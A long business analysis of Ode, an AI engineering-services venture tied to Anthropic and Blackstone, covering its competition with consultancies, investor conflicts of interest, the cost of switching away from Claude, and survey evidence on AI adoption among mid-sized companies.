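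Bek is also cautious about automating consulting. He thinks management consulting is mostly judgement, which AI will take over later than rule-based work, and he names no start-up well placed to automate it. He is more confident about automating routine IT services, such as installing updates and monitoring systems, so his argument is more worrying for IT outsourcers than for strategy consultants.

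Lichtenberg's article gives no source for its claim that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. The article then mentions Bek's argument and dates it to April, but Bek was already using the ratio in the interview of 9 March. Bek's essay also includes the ratio without citing a source or defining "services", and the figure cannot be traced further in public sources.

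The ratio depends heavily on how it is defined. In Bek's accounting example, it is twelve to one. Another investor, Foundation Capital, makes its own version of the argument in *A system of agents brings 'services as software' to life*, which compares Salesforce's $35 billion in annual revenue with the $1.1 trillion that companies worldwide spend on sales and marketing salaries. That ratio is about 31 to one, but it sets one software company's revenue against the wages of a whole profession.

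Even if the six-to-one ratio is right, it is a poor guide to Ode's market. Bek's list of promising services includes insurance brokerage, recruitment and legal work, which Ode doesn't sell. By his estimates, the ten markets on the list total at least $1.1 trillion, and management consulting makes up only about a quarter of that. Lichtenberg calls consulting a "multitrillion-dollar industry", while Bek puts management consulting at $300 billion to $400 billion.

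### Anthropic's account, and the clients

Anthropic presents Ode as an addition to the Claude Partner Network that serves smaller companies than the big integrators do. In May, Anthropic promised to keep investing in the network, which it launched in March with $100 million for partners' training, technical support and marketing.

The partners described Ode's market somewhat more broadly in July than in May, when they had already called the venture an "enterprise AI services firm". In the July release that Hellman & Friedman published, Chris Taylor spoke of "companies everywhere", and the partners said Ode was growing to meet "enterprise demand". Only Garvan Doyle of Anthropic still referred to mid-sized companies.

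Ode's largest known clients fit Anthropic's account fairly well, since none is among the world's largest enterprises. The biggest may be Baker Tilly, an American firm in an international network of independent firms that together have 50,000 professionals and $6.8 billion in revenue. Baker Tilly sells tax, audit and advisory services, as Deloitte and PwC do, so Ode is helping one of their smaller competitors.

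Price doesn't clearly separate Ode's clients from the consultancies'. A company that can pay Ode a few million dollars, as LogicGate did, could also pay a consultancy. Anthropic may be right that the largest integrators give such companies less attention, but it has published no evidence for this.

The overlap is much clearer with Anthropic's smaller partners. Channel Dive, a trade publication, describes a "midmarket move" by Anthropic that includes an entry level for service providers with ten Claude-certified practitioners. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026), more than 40,000 firms had applied to join the network by June. Above the entry level, the network has three tiers, and each tier's requirements are the same for firms of every size.

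| Tier | Certified staff | Customers using Claude in production | Published customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, in at least three regions | 15 |

With about 160 engineers, Ode could reach Preferred but not Global Premier. Casper Studios reached Select in June, two months before Ode bought it. By these measures, Ode has more in common with the network's specialist firms than with Accenture, and it is more likely to bid against them for work.

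Some of those firms also have an owner who can introduce them to potential clients. Millward points out that Apollo, one of Ode's investors, has owned Trace3, another Claude partner, since 2025. Apollo could recommend either Ode or Trace3 to its portfolio companies.

### What the consultancies and smaller partners did

The large consultancies responded to AI developers mainly by forming alliances with them, starting before Ode existed. Accenture announced partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic within days of each other in December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture agreed to train 30,000 people on Claude.

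In May, KPMG became a preferred consultant for private equity, which puts it close to Ode's own market. EPAM, an American software-services firm, also signed a multiyear partnership. According to CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*, EPAM had about 1,600 certified staff and planned to have more than 10,000. Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026) reports that Bain entered at the top tier in August, although Bain is also a partner in OpenAI's Deployment Company.

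The numbers in these announcements can mislead. *How Anthropic is devouring IT services*, by the analyst firm Horses for Sources, counts over a million practitioners "already committed to Claude delivery". Most of that total comes from Deloitte, which gave Claude to 470,000 employees, and Cognizant, which gave it to 350,000. Many of them probably use it for their own emails and reports. In June, Anthropic said that just over 10,000 consultants across all its partners were certified to build with Claude.

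Consultancies are also copying Ode's way of working. Inc. Russia reports that Deloitte, Accenture and others are forming their own teams of AI engineers to work inside clients' businesses, but gives no team sizes or dates. Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon also have such teams. Millward writes that these suppliers present the teams as complementing their partners' work, which is also how Anthropic describes Ode.

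Anthropic's smaller partners have said little about Ode in public. CRN, a trade publication for firms that sell and install technology, covered the May announcement in *Anthropic Forms AI Services Company Amid Claude Partner Network Push* (Millward, 2026). The report quoted an executive at Caylent, who talked about how customers use Claude but not about the new company. In August, Trace3's technology chief told CRN that his firm was moving up the partner programme quickly, but he didn't comment on Ode.

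Consultancies may not mind Ode, since demand for Claude is high, but they also have reasons to be careful about what they say. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* requires partners to get its written consent before they publicly discuss their part in the programme. They remain free to criticise Ode, but Anthropic can end the agreement on 30 days' notice and change the benefits at any time.

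Another clause could matter more if Ode competes for their clients. Before a partner gives Anthropic a customer's contact details, it must have any consent needed for Anthropic, or another "Anthropic-authorized partner", to approach that customer with offers. If Ode has joined the network as planned, it could make those offers, though there is no public sign that this has happened. Anthropic also offers partners "deal protection", which in this trade usually means that a supplier won't help a second firm take a sale the first has registered. Anthropic did not say in its June announcement how this would work if the second firm were Ode.

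### Indian IT firms and share prices

If Bek is right, India's large IT firms have the most to lose, because they do so much outsourced, rule-based work. On 12 May, shares in Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) fell 4% and those in Infosys 3.8%, while an index of Indian IT shares fell 3.4% and the wider market just over 1%. Mint's *IT stocks crack over AI-native firms’ entry into software services* attributes the fall in IT shares to OpenAI's launch of the Deployment Company the day before. Modak (2026), in *OpenAI's Tomoro buy triggers sharp decline in Tech stocks*, links it to the consultancy OpenAI was buying for that venture. Neither article attributes the fall to Anthropic's announcement eight days earlier.

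Sushovon Nayak, an analyst at the brokerage Anand Rathi, told Mint that OpenAI was the greater threat because it was bypassing integrators, while Anthropic's venture relied on them to deploy its technology. That contrast now looks weak, because Anthropic's venture bought its own engineering firm nine days later, and several consultancies and integrators are partners in OpenAI's. Karan Uppal of PhillipCapital saw the two launches as proof that installing AI in old systems is hard and needs people who know those systems, which is the expertise the Indian firms sell. He added that investors feared large clients would now give more of this work to the AI companies.

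The same index had fallen further on other days in 2026. It lost 5.9% on 4 February, after Anthropic released a tool for in-house lawyers (Aravindh, 2026, *Tech stocks sink as Anthropic AI triggers global selloff*). On 3 June it lost 5.6%, and TCS fell by 8.3%. *IT stocks plunge on renewed AI fears* (Sethuraman, 2026) attributes that drop to weak American technology shares and to worries about "revenue deflation", where clients pay less for the same work because AI makes it faster. In April the heads of four of India's five largest IT firms had said that AI was already reducing their revenue. Investors seem to worry more about what the models can do than about which company installs them.

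Eight days after its shares fell, TCS announced an alliance with Anthropic. TCS would train 50,000 employees on Claude and set up a dedicated business unit, according to Business Today's *TCS partners with Anthropic to train 50,000 employees on Claude* (2026). The two companies probably began negotiating before the shares fell.

Accenture's shares had a similar year until the autumn. They were down 34% for 2026 shortly before 1 October, when the company reported better results than analysts expected. Accenture, the largest integrator, was still growing five months after Anthropic announced its venture. Mint says the shares then rose 22%. The Daily Upside's *Accenture’s Strong Earnings Bring Welcome Good News for Software Stocks* gives 16%, but also says they were still down 18% for the year, which fits Mint's figure better. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that Julie Sweet, the chief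 executive, called AI a "tailwind" and said more than 400 clients had begun their first advanced AI work with Accenture during the year. Sweet acknowledged that AI was lowering what Accenture earned from existing work, but said new kinds of work were making up for it.

### Whether Ode gets better access to Claude

In May, the partners announced "close coordination" between the venture and Anthropic's research and product teams. In the joint release, Anthropic did not promise Ode new models before anyone else or information that other partners couldn't have. Lichtenberg went further, writing that the venture combines installation with "ownership of the underlying model", but Claude belongs to Anthropic, not Ode.

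Other partners get some of the same help. CRN's *Claude Maker Anthropic’s Channel Strategy Takes Shape* reports that Anthropic planned to provide them with Applied AI engineers for live customer deals and technical architects for complicated projects. Anthropic also advertised a partner summit where its leaders would talk about its product plans and research.

In September Anthropic chose Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", according to Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Joins Anthropic’s AI Safety Effort*. Accenture's evaluators work inside Anthropic, where they test its safeguards and try to make its models misbehave. That work may involve unreleased models, so Accenture may even see some models before Ode does. Anthropic would presumably forbid the evaluators to share what they learn with colleagues who sell consulting, so this early access may do little to help Accenture win clients.

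The partner agreement is non-exclusive, but it doesn't show whether Ode, Accenture or both have better terms than the standard ones. It leaves the details of each benefit to a separate guide, and any contract that a partner negotiates individually with Anthropic takes priority over it.

Ode's most likely advantage is the attention it gets from Anthropic. If Anthropic lent it 20 engineers, there would be one for every eight of Ode's own. Giving the 10,000 certified consultants at other firms the same support would take 1,250 engineers, more than the roughly 800 forward-deployed engineers that Barron's estimated Anthropic and OpenAI had between them. An Ode engineer with a problem could ask an Anthropic colleague on the same project, while a consultant at a small partner might wait days for an answer.

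Earlier access to models would help Ode most with maintenance. If it received a new version of Claude two weeks before release, it could rerun its tests on every client's system and fix whatever had changed before the client noticed. A partner that got the model on release day would start those tests two weeks later. The delay would matter to a client whose system runs every day, but would make little difference to a project that lasts a year.

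## Objections about conflicts of interest and dependence on one supplier

Blackstone owns Citrin Cooperman, the accounting group that hired Ode in August. It also owns part of Ode and holds shares in Anthropic, which earns money whenever a client's new tools use Claude. When Blackstone recommends Ode to a company it owns, it may be recommending the best engineers available or helping its other investments at that company's expense. It could do the latter without bad faith, since people tend to think well of a business they helped to found. The client's managers answer to the same owner, so they are poorly placed to object.

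Another objection is that any client, whoever owns it, may find it expensive to stop using Claude after building its daily work around it.

### Where a dollar goes

Suppose a Blackstone fund owns 60% of a company and other shareholders own 40%. The company pays Ode a fixed $2.4 million for a project that costs Ode $1.6 million. Engineers and other costs account for 67 cents of each dollar, and the other 33 cents is profit. If Blackstone owns a fifth of Ode, as the reported commitments suggest, its share of that profit is a little under 7 cents, and so is Anthropic's.

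The company then starts paying Anthropic to use Claude, and Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after direct costs. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu, a Kenyan news site, so its shareholders gain only if the shares rise. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026), a repost of a market blog, puts the valuation at the top of November's price range at $1.4 trillion. That is about 17 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. If investors kept paying that multiple, an extra dollar of yearly revenue would add $17 to Anthropic's value. Blackstone, which owned about 0.3% of Anthropic in February, would gain about 5 cents of that.

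If the project is useless, the Blackstone fund loses 60 cents of every dollar the company spent, far more than Blackstone can earn back through Ode and Anthropic. Blackstone therefore has little reason to push worthless projects. The conflict of interest is stronger when Ode charges more than another supplier would for equally good work.

Say a competitor would do the same job for $2 million. Private-equity managers typically keep about 20% of a fund's profits, and the fund's clients receive the rest. If Blackstone bought its stake in Ode with its own capital, choosing Ode over the competitor would have these effects:

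| Who | Effect of choosing Ode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone itself | gains $112,000 | $160,000 from Ode's profit, less $48,000 of its share of the fund's profits |
| The fund's clients | lose $192,000 | the company they mostly own paid $400,000 too much |
| The company's other shareholders | lose $160,000 | they bear 40% of the extra cost and own none of Ode |

The result changes if the fund that owns the company also owns the stake in Ode. The fund then receives the $160,000 but is still $80,000 worse off than if it had chosen the competitor, so Blackstone has no financial reason to prefer Ode. The result therefore depends on whose money paid for the stake, which Blackstone has not made public.

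The company's lenders could lose too. A company with an EBITDA of $20 million and $120 million of debt owes six times its EBITDA. An unnecessary $1 million a year in running costs would raise that to 6.3 times, which leaves less room for a bad year. Managers often own shares and earn bonuses based on profit, so an overpriced project reduces their pay. They may also take the blame for a failed project that they felt unable to refuse.

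### The founders' other dealings with Anthropic

Blackstone has invested in Anthropic at least three times. Goldman Sachs' *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation* (2025) lists it among the investors in the September 2025 round, along with General Atlantic, GIC and Goldman's own growth-equity arm. The usual figure for Blackstone's stake, about $1 billion, comes from an unnamed source in Reuters' *Blackstone boosts stake in AI startup Anthropic to about $1 billion* (2026), who put Anthropic's valuation at about $350 billion. Blackstone's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), confirms that Blackstone funds invested again in May at a valuation of $965 billion, less than four weeks after the partners announced Ode. The current size of the stake is not public, but the shares Blackstone held in February had more than doubled in value by May.

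Some of Blackstone's shares in Anthropic belong to clients who may have no stake in the companies that hire Ode. Blackstone's February investment in Anthropic came mainly from BXPE, its private-equity fund for wealthy individuals, according to Private Equity Wire's *Blackstone increases stake in AI firm Anthropic to $1bn*. A pension fund, meanwhile, might have its money in an older Blackstone fund that owns an accounting firm. If the accounting firm paid for Claude, the pension fund would bear part of the cost and the individuals in BXPE would get part of the benefit.

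Blackstone also earns more when its Anthropic shares rise in value. Its private wealth fund, BXPE, returned 4.3% in May, its best month since launch, and Private Equity Wire's *Anthropic drives record monthly gain for Blackstone private wealth fund* attributes the gain to Anthropic. Medici List, a machine-written summary of the fund's annual report, puts the management fee at 1.25% of the fund's value each year. At that rate, a $1 billion rise in the value of BXPE's Anthropic shares would bring Blackstone another $12.5 million a year.

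Blackstone is also about to become a large lender. On 26 October, Blackstone and three banks announced a $63 billion financing for chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease for five years. Blackstone's funds committed $9 billion of the roughly $18 billion in junior debt, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026). The borrower is a company set up to own the equipment, but Anthropic guarantees the rent that will repay the loans.

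The 10% interest rate comes from people who spoke to the Financial Times. Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal* reports that fees and a discount on the price of the debt would take the return above 10%, while borrowers with similar credit ratings usually pay about 7%. Infobae's *Anthropic acepta pagar intereses del 10% a Blackstone* (2026) notes that neither company answered journalists' questions about the exact terms. At 10%, the interest on the full $9 billion would be $900 million a year, three times what Blackstone reportedly committed to Ode.

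The rate is high partly because of the risk. If Anthropic stopped paying, the senior lenders would collect first, and Broadcom, which makes the chips, has guaranteed them 72.5% of the amount owed. In Observer's example, Anthropic still owes $100 and the equipment sells for $60, so Broadcom would pay another $12.50. Blackstone's funds have no such guarantee and would depend on whatever was left.

A lender in that position wants Anthropic to have plenty of revenue, which could be a reason to recommend Claude. But the amounts are too small to make the debt noticeably safer. Anthropic's rent on its Broadcom-related leases comes to $161.2 billion before interest, or about $32 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. If all of Blackstone's 275 or so companies spent $1 million a year on Claude, the total would equal less than 1% of that annual rent.

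Apollo has a similar interest. It and Blackstone led a $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic in June, and the junior debt paid 8.5%, according to The Paypers.

Goldman has a lead role in the November share offering, and Mint reports that it and Morgan Stanley had the most coveted positions among more than 20 banks. Goldman earns fees from such work and has good reason to keep Anthropic as a client. That could make it reluctant to press Ode to use a competitor's cheaper model, even if Ode would profit. There is no evidence that this has happened, and Goldman also has a reason to want OpenAI to succeed, because it has invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company.

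Blackstone also holds stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Quartz (2026), and it has said that nine of its ten best-appreciating investments were linked to AI (Binnie, Reuters, July). About 7% of the assets it manages, or close to $100 billion, are in AI infrastructure. An owner with this much invested in AI may be fairly neutral between Claude and its competitors, but it is less likely to be neutral about whether a company needs an AI project at all.

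### The charge that the money is circular

Critics call an investment circular when the money soon returns to the investor as sales. Freedom Bunker applies the word to the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic's suppliers, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google, agreed to buy alongside the public offering. Nvidia, for example, pays Anthropic for shares, and Anthropic spends some of that money on Nvidia's chips. This does little harm if Anthropic earns enough from its customers to buy the chips without the investment. Otherwise, the suppliers' sales overstate real demand and will fall when the investment stops.

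Ode's funding is circular to a small degree, because Blackstone invests in Ode and companies that Blackstone owns pay Ode for its services. About half of Ode's clients reportedly belong to its investors' portfolios, so part of its early revenue comes from this arrangement. But most of the money soon goes to engineers as pay instead of returning to the investors, and the clients' payments ultimately come from their own customers.

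Ode is also far too small to support Anthropic financially. Its $1.5 billion in commitments is a sixth of Blackstone's planned junior lending, less than 6% of the suppliers' share purchase and about 0.3% of the $475 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay for computing. Only a fraction of that $1.5 billion could reach Anthropic as payment for Claude.

Concentration risk is more serious. A Blackstone client could own Anthropic shares, debt used to finance its chips and part of a company whose operations depend on Claude, and lose money on all three if Anthropic got into trouble. Observer reports that, according to the Bank of England, some private credit funds wanted to sell part of their AI and data-centre holdings because they had so much invested in them.

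### What American law requires

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a firm that manages other people's investments is a fiduciary, which means it must act in its clients' best interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, explained this duty in a statement in the Federal Register (2019). The statement allows an adviser to trade through a broker in the same group if the adviser fully discloses the conflict and the client gives informed consent. The adviser doesn't have to recommend the cheapest option if other factors make a more expensive one better for the client.

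These passages are about brokers and investments, but the same reasoning would probably apply to Ode. Blackstone could recommend Ode even if Ode charged more than a competitor, provided Blackstone had good reason to think Ode would do better work and had told its clients about its stake. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, an adviser that doubts a client can give informed consent must remove or reduce the conflict. A lawyers' commentary on Mondaq adds that the duty may be lighter for sophisticated clients, such as large pension funds, than for ordinary savers.

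In law, the client is normally the fund. Its investors often decide whether to consent through a committee of their representatives. The portfolio company's minority shareholders have no say in that committee and must rely on the duties that the company's directors owe to the company. Lenders rely on their loan contracts, which often require any dealings with the owner's affiliates to be on normal commercial terms. But these clauses tend to define an affiliate as a business under the same control, and no investor is known to control Ode. The clauses might therefore not cover Ode, even if the owner receives a fifth of Ode's profits.

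The SEC has penalised Blackstone before over money from portfolio companies. In October 2015 three of the firm's advisory businesses agreed to pay nearly $39 million, most of it to fund investors, according to the SEC's *Blackstone Charged With Disclosure Failures* (2015). The case was mainly about monitoring fees, which portfolio companies pay their private-equity owner for advice. When Blackstone sold companies or listed them on the stock market, it collected future years' fees early. MarketWatch's *SEC Fines Blackstone Group $39 Million Over Fee Disclosure Omissions* (2015) explains that this reduced the companies' value before the sale. Blackstone also obtained a better discount on legal fees for itself than for its funds. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

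Blackstone told Fortune (2015) that early collection was common in the industry, that it had disclosed each fee when it received it, and that the investors' committee had not objected. The SEC objected that Blackstone hadn't told investors about the practice before they committed their money, but it did not say that such fees were always wrong. Four months earlier KKR, another private-equity firm, had agreed to pay about $30 million over charges that it had misallocated more than $17 million in expenses.

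Blackstone's 2015 monitoring-fee case is relevant to Ode because many portfolio companies belong to funds that raised their money before Ode existed. Those funds' original documents can't have named Ode, though they may give general permission to use suppliers in which the manager has an interest. A manager that relied on such a clause might repeat Blackstone's mistake, so it would be safer to tell the fund's investor committee about Ode and ask for consent. The comparison is limited because Ode does new work for its fee, while Blackstone was collecting payment for years of advice it had not yet given. There is no public sign that a regulator has questioned Ode's sales to its investors' portfolio companies.

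### What it costs to leave Claude

Customers can often leave Anthropic without breaking a long-term contract. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that many large customers had no such contract, Business Today reports. The difficulty of leaving is mostly technical and varies from one part of a system to another.

| Part of the system | How easily it moves to another model |
|---|---|
| Cleaned-up data and conventional code | Easily, because they don't depend on the model |
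| Test cases with agreed answers | Easily; they also show whether the new model is good enough |
| Connections to other software | Often easily, if they use an open standard that several AI developers support |
| Written instructions for the model | The text moves, but engineers must test it again and rewrite parts, because another model may respond differently |
| Rules for when a person checks the work | Only after new tests, because another model makes different mistakes |
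| Features of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Tag | Hardly at all; the client needs a substitute |
| Staff habits, security reviews and privacy agreements | Slowly, because the client must retrain people and approve a new supplier |

Nobody has published the cost of moving a system built by Ode to another model, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of scale. If a system took 8,000 hours to build and engineers had to redo 15% of that work to change models, the 1,200 hours would cost $360,000 at $300 an hour. If Claude costs the client $300,000 a year and another model would do the job for half that, the client would recover the cost of the move in 2.4 years. A private-equity owner that planned to sell in two years would probably keep Claude. If only 5% of the work needed redoing, the client would recover the cost in less than ten months.

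On the same figures, Anthropic could raise its price by up to $120,000 a year, or 40%, before moving became cheaper for the client. This assumes that a competitor charges the same $300,000 and that the client expects to use the system for another three years. A client can also pay more without a price increase, because Anthropic charges by use. The technology analyst Evans (2026) describes finance chiefs getting "a nasty surprise" from their Claude Code bills, and reports that Uber had used up its 2026 budget.

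Model quality is another reason for a client to want the option of using other suppliers. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models fell behind OpenAI's in practical use in the third quarter of 2026 and regained the lead with Opus 5.5. A client that could switch cheaply might have had better results for a few months. But a client that spent $360,000 on switching in August might have wanted to switch back by the autumn, so a temporary lead is rarely worth a full switch. Being able to send some work to another model when it is clearly better is more useful.

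Dependence on Claude makes the conflict of interest worse. The engineers who built a client's system are the people best able to move it to another model, and they work for a company that Anthropic partly owns.

### Replies, and the contract terms that would support them

Ode's defenders can answer that its engineers may use competitors' models. TNW reports that Eddie Siegel plays down the choice of model, comparing it to choosing a programming language. The comparison also supports the critics, since changing a finished program's language usually means rewriting it. Financial Express reports that Ode will use rival AI "when required", which leaves open who decides when that is.

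A contract could give that decision to the client. It could also require Ode to run the client's test cases on at least one competing model before launch and once a year afterwards, and report the errors and costs. Once the test cases exist, running them is cheap compared with a project that costs millions. To make leaving practical, the client should own the instructions and test cases as well as the code, and hold its own account for Claude. Ode could promise to help with a move at a fixed hourly rate.

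Managers can decline to use Ode and hire KPMG or another Claude partner instead, and no owner is known to have ordered a company to use Ode. But that freedom means little if Ode is the only supplier the owner has introduced. Competing bids would help, as would a written statement of the owner's interests in Ode and Anthropic. Directors with no ties to the owner could then approve the contract. Ode could also promise its investors' companies the same prices it charges independent clients for similar work, which would protect minority shareholders and lenders too.

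The most convincing reply is that owners lose when projects fail, because a useless system costs them much more through their stake in the client than they can gain through their stake in Ode. This incentive gives less protection against a price that is somewhat too high. The Information reports that Ode wants to charge by results more often. That would help if the fee depended on savings after the cost of running Claude. A bonus based on the client's EBITDA accounts for that cost automatically.

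Even so, Anthropic and Ode's other owners could disagree about which model to use. If the client pays $300,000 a year for Claude, a model at half the price would save it another $150,000 a year. If Ode receives 30% of the client's savings, it would earn an extra $45,000, and Anthropic's fifth of that would be $9,000. But Anthropic would lose the $300,000 in Claude payments, about $255,000 of which is profit after direct costs. The other owners would want the cheaper model and Anthropic would not, so the client would benefit from a contract that gave Anthropic no say in the choice. Ode has not published its contracts, and it is not known whether they include any of these terms.

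## Do mid-sized companies lack engineers, and does outside help improve results?

Ode's backers assume that mid-sized companies want AI in their main operations but lack people who can build it, and that outside engineers can raise these companies' profits by more than the fee. Official surveys partly support the claim about missing skills. The claim about profits is harder to judge, because researchers have run good trials of ordinary management consulting but hardly any of hands-on help with AI.

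### How AI use varies with company size

American mid-sized companies are only slightly less likely than large ones to use AI. In early May 2026, 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees used it, compared with 37% of those with at least 250, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). About 20% of all firms did.

The gap is much wider in Europe. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article from the AI Council at BCCI, a Bulgarian business body, gives 2025 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. AI use was 17% among companies with 10 to 49 staff, 30% among those with 50 to 249 and 55% among larger ones. The two surveys aren't directly comparable because Eurostat asks about a list of technologies and leaves out financial companies, including community banks.

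Both surveys set a low bar for counting a business as an AI user. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any function during the past two weeks, so a manufacturer counts if its marketing staff asked a chatbot to draft one advertisement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses more detailed questions from the same survey. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three functions or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common function, and production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. About 117,000 businesses answered, only around one in ten of those asked.

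British figures are similar. The share of businesses using AI has almost tripled since late 2023, according to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, but the average number of AI technologies per business has risen only from about 1.4 to 1.6. So the backers are right that many companies have started using AI but haven't made it part of their main operations.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025 with a survey of executives in which 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Most of the gap probably comes from counting workers instead of firms. Companies with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Those with 100 to 249 employees make up 1.5% of firms and employ about 10% of workers.

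### The reasons companies give

Eurostat asks companies that have considered AI but don't use it what stopped them. AI World reports that 69% of the medium-sized ones and 65% of the large ones cited a lack of relevant expertise. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives much lower figures from the same survey, 10.5% and 10.3%. These appear to be shares of all companies of each size, including those that already use AI and those that never considered it.

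The two sets of figures are more useful together. If 10.5% of all medium-sized companies equals 69% of those that considered AI and held back, then about 15% of medium-sized companies considered AI and held back. For large companies the result is about 16%. Markeviciute's other figures can then be converted in the same way:

| Reason for not using AI | 50 to 249 employees | 250 or more employees |
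|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 69% | 65% |
| Worries about data protection and privacy | 52% | 59% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 49% | 51% |
| Data missing or not good enough | 43% | 44% |
| Doesn't work with existing equipment or software | 42% | 38% |
| Cost | 37% | 35% |
| Ethical concerns | 23% | 21% |
| AI not useful to the company | 14% | 10% |

Lack of expertise is the most common reason both medium-sized and large companies give for holding back from AI, which supports the argument made by Ode's backers. But large companies that held back cite it almost as often as medium-sized ones, so it doesn't explain why medium-sized companies use AI less.

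The explanation seems to lie with companies that never considered AI. If 30% of medium-sized companies use it and 15% considered it but held back, about 55% did neither, compared with about 29% of large companies. This difference accounts for the whole gap in AI use between the two sizes. Eurostat doesn't ask these companies for their reasons. Some may have nobody who knows what AI can do, which is also a lack of expertise. Such a company would need someone to show it a worthwhile use before it needed an engineer.

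American companies that don't plan to use AI mostly say they have no need for it. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that 63% of such companies in North Carolina called AI "not applicable" to their operations. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, 7% cost and 6% a lack of skilled workers. Smith found that the state's results closely track the national ones. But about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so these answers come mostly from very small firms and are weak evidence about mid-sized companies such as regional health systems.

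Other surveys give a mixed picture:

- The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that the most common barriers were the lack of an identified need and limited AI skills.
- Half of the small and medium-sized firms in an OECD survey named a skills shortage as their main barrier, and 40% pointed to maintenance costs, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*.
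- In an EU poll from October 2026, high investment costs (50%), legal uncertainty (49%) and lack of expertise (48%) were almost level, as EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports.

The EU poll also covered software that schedules and monitors employees, which may be why legal worries ranked so high. It included companies up to medium size, so it reflects Ode's market more closely than the North Carolina figures do.

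None of these surveys separates a shortage of engineers from other gaps in knowledge. A company may choose "lack of expertise" because it can't connect Claude to an old database, its managers don't know which process to start with, or nobody can judge whether the answers are good enough. Ode could help with all three, as well as with poor data and incompatible software. It can do much less about unclear laws, and a $2.4 million project wouldn't help a company that finds AI too expensive.

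In an Economic Index report on how people and businesses use Claude, Anthropic (2025) said it hoped outside researchers would study why firms can automate some tasks and not others. The published data classify business use by task, not by company size, so they can't show whether mid-sized companies are worse off. Anthropic found that complex tasks needed long inputs, and suggested that companies whose information is scattered or unwritten would struggle to automate them. Collecting that information takes people who know the business as well as programmers.

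### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Companies that sell help with AI often cite a figure from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in July 2025. The figure is usually quoted as showing that 95% of companies' AI pilots bring no return, which would be a strong argument for hiring specialists if it were true.

The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, according to Virtualization Review (2025). Fortune (2025) instead reports 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. On either account, the sample isn't random. Companies are more likely to announce some projects than others, and leaders who attend conferences may not be typical.

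Press accounts also differ on what counted as success. Fortune describes the successful 5% as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", while PPC Land describes the rest as having no measurable effect on profit and loss. A tool that halved the time a nursing home spends on authorisations would save money without raising revenue, so it would not count as a success by Fortune's description but might by PPC Land's.

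The report's breakdown is less dramatic than the headline. About 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put such a tool into use with a marked and lasting benefit, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The other 80% of organisations never ran a pilot, so they don't count as failed pilots. About 40% of organisations succeeded with general tools such as ChatGPT.

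The 5% figure may also represent only about three organisations, if it is based on the 52 interviewed. Even if those 52 were a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

According to AiNews, the report also found that projects with specialised vendors succeeded about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for in-house projects. This finding is more directly useful to Ode. But both rates are far above the 5% overall figure, so "success" must mean something else here, probably that the company put the tool into use. The gap may also reflect which companies chose to hire vendors. Those companies may have had bigger budgets or easier tasks, and some others may have built in-house only because no vendor offered what they needed.

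Project NANDA develops technology for AI agents that learn and work together, so its researchers had an interest in concluding that most failures came from AI systems that don't learn from feedback. The conclusion could still be right. They finished their fieldwork in June 2025, when models could do much less than they can now. The report is reasonable evidence that many organisations struggled to move from a trial to regular use in early 2025. It can't support a precise failure rate, and it doesn't show that outside engineers would have solved the problem.

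*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for the same general point. It reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives at a representative sample of firms. More than 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years, and firms expected it to add 1.4% over the next three. Large gains were still unusual at the time of the survey, between November 2025 and January 2026. But the 80% includes firms that had barely started using AI, so it doesn't mean that four-fifths of AI projects failed.

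### What trials of consulting found

The effect of consultants is hard to measure because companies that hire them differ from those that don't. Some clients are growing and have money to spend, and others are in trouble. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it uses a lottery to choose which companies get help, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

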